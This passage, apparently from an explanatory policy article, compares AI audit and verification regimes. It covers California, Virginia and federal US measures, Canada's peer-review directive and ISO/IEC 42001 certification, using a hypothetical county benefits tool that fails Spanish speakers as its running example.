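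AB 1405 also requires auditors to report any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. This would help outsiders judge an audit, but the report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require the client to publish it. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the register, but they will find misconduct hard to spot if they can't read the reports.

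### Virginia and the federal government

Virginia has only commissioned a study. HB 797 (Virginia General Assembly, *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science*, 2026) directed a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether the state should develop a framework for verification organisations. The commission had to consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of risk exist. It had to look into licensing only if it recommended a framework. It makes sense to ask about measurement first, because a licence means little if nobody knows what a competent auditor should measure.

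In June 2026 a federal executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models until July. Access before release suits a pre-deployment check, but outsiders can't tell what a model has to pass. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

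Two proposals in Congress would go further, though neither was law in early December. According to DLA Piper, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would have the federal government license and oversee the verification organisations that large developers hire. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

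### Peer review before launch in Canada

Canada's directive applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make or support decisions about people. Before putting a system into production, a department has to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that rates the system's likely impact from level I to level IV. Under the directive's 2024 text, systems above level I also need peer review. The reviewers can come from another public body, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a contractor.

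The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* clarified that a department must publish both the impact assessment and the reviewers' findings, in full or as a summary, before it launches the system. They also extended the directive to internal uses such as hiring and the security screening of employees.

Publishing the findings before launch gives journalists, lawyers and the people affected a chance to object before the system harms anyone. Neither the AI Act nor the Illinois law gives them an outside assessor's findings before launch. However, the department commissions the review of its own system. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* defines a process and proposes roles for those involved, to make reviews more consistent. The government released it in January 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

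A critical review doesn't automatically stop a launch. Level III systems need approval from the department's head, and level IV systems from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, but the directive sets no error rate at which either approver must refuse. If the hypothetical county followed these rules, it would have to publish a reviewer's finding that the tool fails for Spanish, but it could still use the tool. The directive also doesn't apply to private companies, so it wouldn't cover most hiring or lending tools.

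### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Many companies seek certification under the 2023 standard ISO/IEC 42001, whether or not a law requires any check. The standard sets out how an organisation should run an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which it develops or uses AI. The organisation must assess risks and impacts, set objectives, keep records, carry out internal audits and correct problems. It decides which of its activities the system covers and which of the standard's suggested controls apply, but it must justify leaving out any control.

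A certification body first reviews an organisation's documents, then visits or interviews staff to see whether they follow the procedures. Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. A certificate is evidence that the organisation has a working process for managing AI, but not that any particular product is accurate, fair or safe.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. A national accreditation body can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent and impartial. Accreditation gives buyers a reason to trust a certifier's judgement of a management system, but that judgement doesn't cover individual products.

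The benefit tool's vendor could therefore hold a valid certificate from an accredited body even though its tool wrongly rejects far too many Spanish speakers. The vendor might have a sound procedure for setting error limits but have set only a single limit for all applicants combined. The county could still reasonably ask bidders for a certificate, since a company with no procedure for recording errors is unlikely to notice such a problem. The county would also need to ask for error rates in each language.
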